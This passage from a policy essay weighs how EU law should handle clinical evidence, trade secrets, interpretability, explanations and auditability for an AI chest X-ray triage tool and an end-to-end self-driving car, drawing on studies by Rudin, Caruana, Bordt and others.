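The MDR requires clinical evidence for every AI product, but the evidence in the manufacturer's file isn't public. Manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so the X-ray tool, which is probably in class IIa or IIb, wouldn't need one. The AI Act's public database doesn't make up for this, because the duty to register high-risk systems covers the uses in Annex III, not medical devices as such.

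Hospitals therefore depend largely on research papers. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined 173 CE-marked AI products on the market in March 2023. Two thirds had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. But only 31% had evidence about effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs, rather than technical performance or accuracy. Of the papers added since 2020, 45% were independent of the manufacturer.

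A newer survey found similar gaps in a field close to the X-ray tool. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, looked at 16 CE-marked products that analyse lung nodules on CT scans:

- Six products had no peer-reviewed evidence.
- Of the 60 studies on the other ten, only four tested the AI prospectively, on new patients as they came in.
- Only 15 studies used scans from more than one manufacturer's equipment, so most couldn't show whether a product depended on a particular make of scanner.
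- No study measured whether patients were better off.

A product may have been tested even if no paper on it has been published, since the notified body may have seen good unpublished data. The surveys measure what a hospital can check before buying. The problem also exists outside Europe. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of AI devices authorised in the United States to registered prospective trials.

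Public product information doesn't necessarily make up for this. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* searched for public documentation on 14 class IIb products. One of them, Annalise Enterprise CXR, looks for 124 kinds of finding on chest X-rays and sorts the radiologist's worklist, much like the invented tool. It had three publications and no entry in EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European study published in October 2026, says clinicians lack relevant information from manufacturers and suggests requiring standard documents like the leaflets that come with medicines. The instructions required by Article 13 of the AI Act could do this from August 2028, if hospitals can read them before they buy.

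### Trade secrets and public scrutiny

Manufacturers have some good reasons for confidentiality. Competitors could copy a network from its parameters or learn from detailed test data, and medical images can identify patients. If an authority published its exact test scenarios, a carmaker could train its network to pass them. A company might also tell an authority less if it expected everything to become public. Tesla asked the Dutch to promise that its data would never become public, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026).

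These reasons are much weaker for distances driven, numbers of failures and definitions of failure. A competitor can't build a better network from knowing that an X-ray tool misses 40% of cancers on portable images. The figure could hurt sales, but only because hospitals would find it useful when choosing a tool.

Secrecy also makes it harder to settle disputes about safety. *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Reuters showed Tesla's safety statistics to 11 traffic-safety researchers, ten of whom criticised them. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. He may have been right, since RDW had also done its own tests. But RDW hadn't published enough of its evidence for the researchers to judge it.

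*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) proposes a compromise in which hospitals would publish which AI tools they use, how they tested them locally, and combined figures on incidents and on problems affecting particular groups, while protecting privacy, security and legitimate trade secrets. Publishing these figures would also help with the shortage of data on small groups. A hospital that sees only 20 cancers a year on portable scanners can't tell whether its X-ray tool has a problem with these cases, but ten such hospitals would together have the 200 needed for a useful comparison.

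## Should EU law require interpretable models or explanations of individual decisions?

The case for requiring auditable decisions is stronger than the case for requiring an interpretable model in every product or an explanation with every output. Interpretable models are realistic when the input is a table of facts about a patient, but much less so when it is an X-ray or a camera image. Explanations of single decisions help engineers find faults, but in a dispute a company can pick the explanation that suits it.

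These are separate duties, and a legislator could impose any of them alone:

| Duty | X-ray tool | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Use an interpretable model | Rank scans by rules a radiologist can follow | Choose manoeuvres by rules an engineer can follow |
| Explain each decision | Attach a reason to every score | Give or store a reason for every manoeuvre |
| Make decisions auditable | Keep the image, score and software version, so that an outsider can rerun and test the network | Keep the camera images and software version from before a crash, for the same purpose |

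EU law has no general duty of the first kind and only parts of the other two.

### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the user can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

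An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in American data. A second model built to explain the tool could imitate it quite well using race, and a judge who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the tool itself uses race.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model. A SHAP value or a gradient doesn't imitate the model and can answer a narrow question exactly, though users may still misread it.

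Rudin's alternative is to have a computer search for the best model that people can read. For a list of if-then rules, the search minimises this sum:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. On data from Broward County, Florida, this method found three rules that use only age, sex and past offences. They predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one error in a COMPAS form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

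But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin acknowledges that it would probably count as interpretable if published. The comparison shows that a long, secret questionnaire can be unnecessary, but it is not evidence about neural networks that analyse images.

### The pneumonia model

Researchers trained several models on the same records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients outside hospital. A neural network was more accurate than a rule-based model, but people could read the rules. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team was surprised by one rule, which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

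The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals immediately admitted patients who had both, sometimes to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Sending them home because a model classed them as low-risk would have deprived them of the treatment that had reduced their risk.

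Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, thinks the neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected for asthma, but Caruana worried about other harmful patterns that the rule-based model hadn't revealed.

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with additive models, which give each fact its own contribution:

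risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f can be a curve, so the model is more flexible than a straight-line formula, but a doctor can still plot every curve and an engineer can change one without changing the others. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that in such a model, a history of heart disease or chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. This pattern is correct for an insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, but dangerous for a doctor deciding who needs that care.

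The model correctly predicted deaths under existing treatment, and the fault lay in planning to use it to decide who gets treated. But someone had to notice that problem first. An ordinary test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma pattern, because asthmatics there really did survive more often. A trial in which the model decided whom to send home might have exposed the problem, but it would have endangered asthmatics.

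But the case doesn't show that the law should ban the neural network. The rule-based model revealed the fault without being used to treat patients. A manufacturer could likewise train an interpretable model alongside the opaque one and ask doctors to read it, although this would reveal only patterns that both models had learned.

### Accuracy on tables, images and roads

Supporters of interpretable models disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using them. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that simple models such as single decision trees are often significantly less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure.

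They may be describing different situations. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved the predictions much more than changing methods did. A benchmark that gives every method the same fixed dataset does not measure this advantage.

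The distinction between accurate and readable models has also become less sharp. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes ModernNCA, a method that predicts from similar earlier cases and has achieved state-of-the-art results on tabular data, though developers must train it separately for each dataset. A doctor could look up the earlier patients behind a prediction but wouldn't fully know why the model selected them, because the method uses deep learning to measure similarity.

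Interpretable models are harder to build for images. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 25 studies in which deep learning diagnosed disease from medical images about as well as health professionals did. A formula short enough to read probably could not do that from a million pixel values. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in this area, but thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, for instance by having the model compare images with examples. An X-ray network might match part of a scan to a nodule from its training data. A radiologist could judge whether the two look alike, but a neural network would still do the matching.

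For driving, the choice is between a car controlled by a single end-to-end neural network and one with separate stages. Engineers can write readable rules for the stage that plans the path, but the stage that detects cyclists will still be a neural network. The two types of car usually also differ in their sensors, maps and training data, so a difference in their collision rates is little evidence of how readable planning affects safety.

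### Validation instead of understanding

Opponents of an interpretability requirement argue that medicine should rely on careful tests of AI, as it does for drugs whose workings are not fully understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Opponents also point out that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much surrounding tissue because theory suggested this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. They add that requiring an interpretable model would harm patients if it missed more cancers than an opaque one.

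The argument is sound where someone has done the tests. Drug companies usually have to run randomised trials, but few published studies of AI products for lung nodules test them on new patients. The comparison with drugs is also limited because a hospital's new scanner may change a network's accuracy but doesn't change aspirin's chemistry.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a less accurate but interpretable model may serve patients better, because the benefit depends on what clinicians do with the output. Suppose an opaque tool makes 8 mistakes in 100 cases and an interpretable one makes 10. If doctors catch 10% of the opaque tool's mistakes and 30% of the interpretable tool's, these remain:

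Opaque: 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 mistakes

Interpretable: 10 × 0.7 = 7 mistakes

The interpretable tool is then slightly safer. But the 30% figure is an assumption, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to accept it without testing. A manufacturer that relies on this argument should test how well doctors perform with each tool.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that professionals and patients will need explanations most while a system is being developed and when hospitals first introduce it. That fits the pneumonia case, in which doctors found the fault before anyone used the model.

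### The case for explaining each decision

A patient's right to choose a treatment is one reason to require explanations. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that doctors should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, partly so that they can discuss it with the patient. If a tool recommends surgery for a patient whose rare condition isn't in the hospital's records, the patient would want to know that the tool didn't take it into account. Rudin gives a similar example from the courts, where some judges may not know that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is.

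The manufacturer could solve both problems by listing the tool's inputs once in the instructions. The patient would need an explanation of an individual output only to learn how much each input affected it.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for helping people contest decisions, because the company that provides them has an interest in making its decisions hard to challenge. They applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction for one person, described by 12 features. One SHAP method gave great weight to the first feature, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave the most weight to the ninth, so a company could, without lying, choose whichever explanation looked better.

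The law could prescribe an explanation method instead of letting the company choose one. But according to Bordt and colleagues, the company could still influence the result through the method's settings, the group of people it uses for comparison and the exact shape of the model. To prevent this, a regulator would have to specify all of these for every type of product and update them as research progressed.

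Bordt and colleagues classify medical decision support as a cooperative setting, where the company and the doctor both want a useful explanation. This holds for the X-ray tool in routine use. But once a patient sues over a missed tumour, the manufacturer has the same incentive as a bank that has refused a loan, so an explanation that was useful to the radiologist may be poor evidence in court.

Finding faults is the least controversial use of post-hoc explanation methods, and even critics of explanation duties accept that these methods can be useful in research. This supports using them during development and after accidents, but it doesn't require giving the user an explanation with every output.

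### False reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explainability methods in health care are unlikely to achieve their aims for individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation and warn against making explainability a requirement. Babic, Gerke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They say post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", in which doctors feel better informed but know no more about how the model works.

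Babic and colleagues add that a duty to explain could make products worse. If regulators approved only models that a simpler model can approximate well, developers would have to avoid some complex models, including accurate ones for analysing images or genetic data.

Defenders of explanations reply that an approximation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can improve clinicians' working knowledge of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The user experiments show that the first two benefits depend on the design and the task. The third is risky because a clinician can use a persuasive explanation to justify a wrong decision as easily as a right one. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also defend the field against its critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

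These criticisms concern post-hoc explanations, so they don't count against interpretable models. Babic and colleagues say that interpretable models are the best choice for some uses. Their alternative to explanations depends on regulators demanding more than they do now. They want well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices, and point out that most AI devices in the United States have reached the market without such a trial.

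Another suggestion is to let users change the inputs and see how the output changes. A doctor could check what risk the model would predict if the patient's blood pressure were lower. The doctor would see the model's actual output, which leaves the company less room to choose a flattering explanation, but would learn only about the cases they try.

### Are people held to a lower standard?

One argument against requiring a full account of a network's inner workings is that the law doesn't need one from people. Radiologists give a reason, such as "irregular edge", and may be wrong about what actually influenced them. Loan officers may likewise cite an applicant's income when the applicant's clothes made the difference. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes the work of researchers who say we "delude ourselves" about how well we understand human decision-makers.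 They think holding more accurate algorithms to a higher standard of transparency could harm society. The magazine points out that much depends on whether the algorithm really is more accurate.

There are good reasons to hold algorithms to a higher standard of explanation than people. People design algorithms and can change them much more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for the result. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and killed 189 people, an automated system had pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. The kind of explanation people give for their own actions would be that the system "thought" the nose was too high. Investigators needed to know that the design relied on one sensor, because engineers could fix that.

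A network's blind spot also affects every hospital that installs it, while a radiologist's affects only one. A lawyer can question the radiologist in court and test their reasons against other scans. It may be impossible to describe what influenced an opaque network's output in words a person would recognise as a reason.

All of this supports a higher standard for design documents, tests and records. It gives less support to requiring a sentence of explanation with each output, which would only imitate the explanations people give. The comparison does suggest that an expert can test a network by running it on other scans, much as the lawyer questions the radiologist.

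### Auditable decisions

A duty to make decisions auditable would let outsiders test them. Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner with enough access to check an explanation against the model can test the decisions directly, which makes the explanation largely redundant. For example, an expert investigating the missed tumour can rerun the network on an altered image. The manufacturer does not choose the expert's experiments, and it can still use any model.

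An audit doesn't tell a patient why a diagnostic tool missed a tumour, which is the main objection to relying on audits. But a post-hoc explanation of an opaque network may not tell them either, and other people can at least repeat an experiment and check its result. Audits also miss faults that nobody thinks to test for, which is a reason to combine them with explanation methods and interpretable comparison models during development.

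Privacy is a more practical problem, because car cameras film passers-by and X-rays are medical data. The car could overwrite its images continuously and keep only the last half minute before a collision. Hospitals already store X-rays, so the X-ray tool would need to add only the score, the software version and any processing of the image before it reached the network. The manufacturer would have to keep a working copy of every version it had sold, which costs money but is much easier than making a network interpretable.

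Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that how to audit an opaque model is still an open research question. A legislator could nevertheless require cars to keep the records now, since no later method of analysis can recover an image that the car has deleted.

### Cost, trade secrets and delay

Interpretable models can take more work to build. Someone who knows the field has to decide which features are meaningful, and the search for the best short model can be computationally hard. Rudin argues that in high-stakes uses this work costs less than a flawed model would, and reports that the search for the three reoffending rules took under a minute. But many organisations have nobody trained to build interpretable models, so a small device manufacturer might have to hire specialists or abandon the product.

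Trade secrets are the harder problem, since a company can hardly charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model. This might work for a risk score that every hospital needs, if health services were willing to pay. It suits car software less well, because the manufacturer has to keep developing and supporting it for years. An audit duty requires much less disclosure, since an expert can test a network confidentially, without publishing its parameters.

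Delay can harm patients too. Suppose an opaque network flags 900 of every 1,000 lung cancers and the best readable alternative flags 880. If a mandate keeps the network off the market for a year in hospitals that see 10,000 lung cancers, 200 fewer patients get flagged. But flagging more cancers doesn't necessarily cure more patients, as the English trial showed. And if the network has an undetected weakness and flags only 860 of every 1,000 in real use, the same delay would lead to 200 more patients being flagged.

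### Middle positions on explanations

A legislator could let manufacturers omit explanations but require them to test any they display. The manufacturer of the X-ray tool would have to show that the coloured patch reflects the network's behaviour and doesn't make radiologists worse at catching mistakes. Günther and colleagues propose something similar with explanation cards, which make the provider responsible for stating which conclusions an explanation supports. Testing would answer much of the complaint about false reassurance. Some manufacturers would drop their explanations to avoid the tests, but users would lose little if those explanations would have failed.

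Another option is to make the duty stricter for systems that act more autonomously. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against opaque medical AI that acts autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. The X-ray tool is partly autonomous because a radiologist makes the diagnosis but the tool sets the order of the queue on its own. A daily check of low-scoring scans would make the tool less autonomous without changing the network.

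Applied to cars, the same distinction would allow the end-to-end network with an attentive driver and forbid it without one. But drivers become less attentive when a system usually works, so the supervised version isn't necessarily safer. A driverless car would also have no driver to use an explanation. The law would do better to require stronger evidence and records as the human's role shrinks.

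### Making the provider justify an opaque X-ray tool

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would forbid an opaque model if an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, which is weaker, would make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter variant would require an interpretable model unless the provider shows that an opaque one is safer.

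For the X-ray tool, the realistic alternative is a hybrid in which a neural network measures the nodule and the points formula ranks the scan based on nodule size, blurred edges and smoking history. A radiologist could measure the nodule instead, but they would have to read the scan to do it, and then there would be no point in moving it up the queue. The hybrid would still be partly opaque, because a radiologist could check the measurement and the points but could not find out why the network overlooked a nodule.

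Suppose the manufacturer tests both designs on 1,000 cancers, with thresholds that produce equally many false alarms. The opaque tool flags 900 and the hybrid 880. They disagree on 100 scans, of which the opaque tool alone flags 60 and the hybrid alone 40. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly:

(60 − 40) ± 1.96 × √(60 + 40) = 20 ± 19.6

The advantage is therefore between almost nothing and 4 percentage points, which barely counts as a gain. With 500 cancers and the same proportions, the interval would include zero, and the stricter variant would keep the same network off the market. Under Rudin's first rule, an authority that wanted to ban the network would have to show that the hybrid was equally good, and 500 cancers would be too few to show that as well. When data are scarce, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and large manufacturers can afford larger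 tests.

Legislators would also have to define "safety gain". If it means flagging more cancers, the opaque tool passes the larger test. If it means better patient outcomes, the tool might fail, but the hybrid would have no proven benefit by that definition either.

A separate argument concerns fairness. Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy for an interpretable model that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, and *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI allocates medical resources. The X-ray queue allocates radiologists' time, so even sceptics about explanations might want an interpretable model here. A hospital could meet part of this demand by publishing its rule, for example that the highest scores go first and nobody waits more than five days. But if the tool gives patients on portable scanners scores that are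 too low, the published rule would not reveal that unfairness. The hospital would therefore also have to publish error rates for such groups.

Rudin's weaker rule fits this product best. The manufacturer would report the hybrid's results alongside the network's, and the notified body could ask whether the network's two extra points of accuracy justify the loss of readability. A manufacturer could deliberately build a poor hybrid to make its network look good, so the notified body should be able to have someone else try to improve the hybrid.

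### Making the provider justify an end-to-end car

The stricter variant works badly for the car. Suppose a car with separate stages has one collision per million kilometres and the end-to-end car has 20% fewer. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, each car would have to drive about:

7.84 × (1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 350 million km

The 7.84 comes from the usual statistical requirements of 95% confidence and 80% power. Both makers would have to leave their software essentially unchanged throughout the comparison. The rule would keep the end-to-end car off the road for years even if it were safer, while the other car would face no such test, although its detector is also opaque. Simulations could shorten the comparison, but an authority would then need evidence that they predict real collisions.

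Reporting a baseline is not easy either. It means training another model on the same images for the X-ray tool, and could mean developing a second driving system for the car.

The manufacturer could instead use readable rules where engineers know how to write them. A separate program could brake whenever radar detects an obstacle within the car's stopping distance, regardless of the network's output. An examiner could read the program and test it on a track, much as examiners test a car's response under R157 when another vehicle cuts in. The program would sometimes brake for a harmless object, and it couldn't predict whether a cyclist was about to turn. The car would still rely on the network for such predictions, and investigators would need the saved images to examine them.
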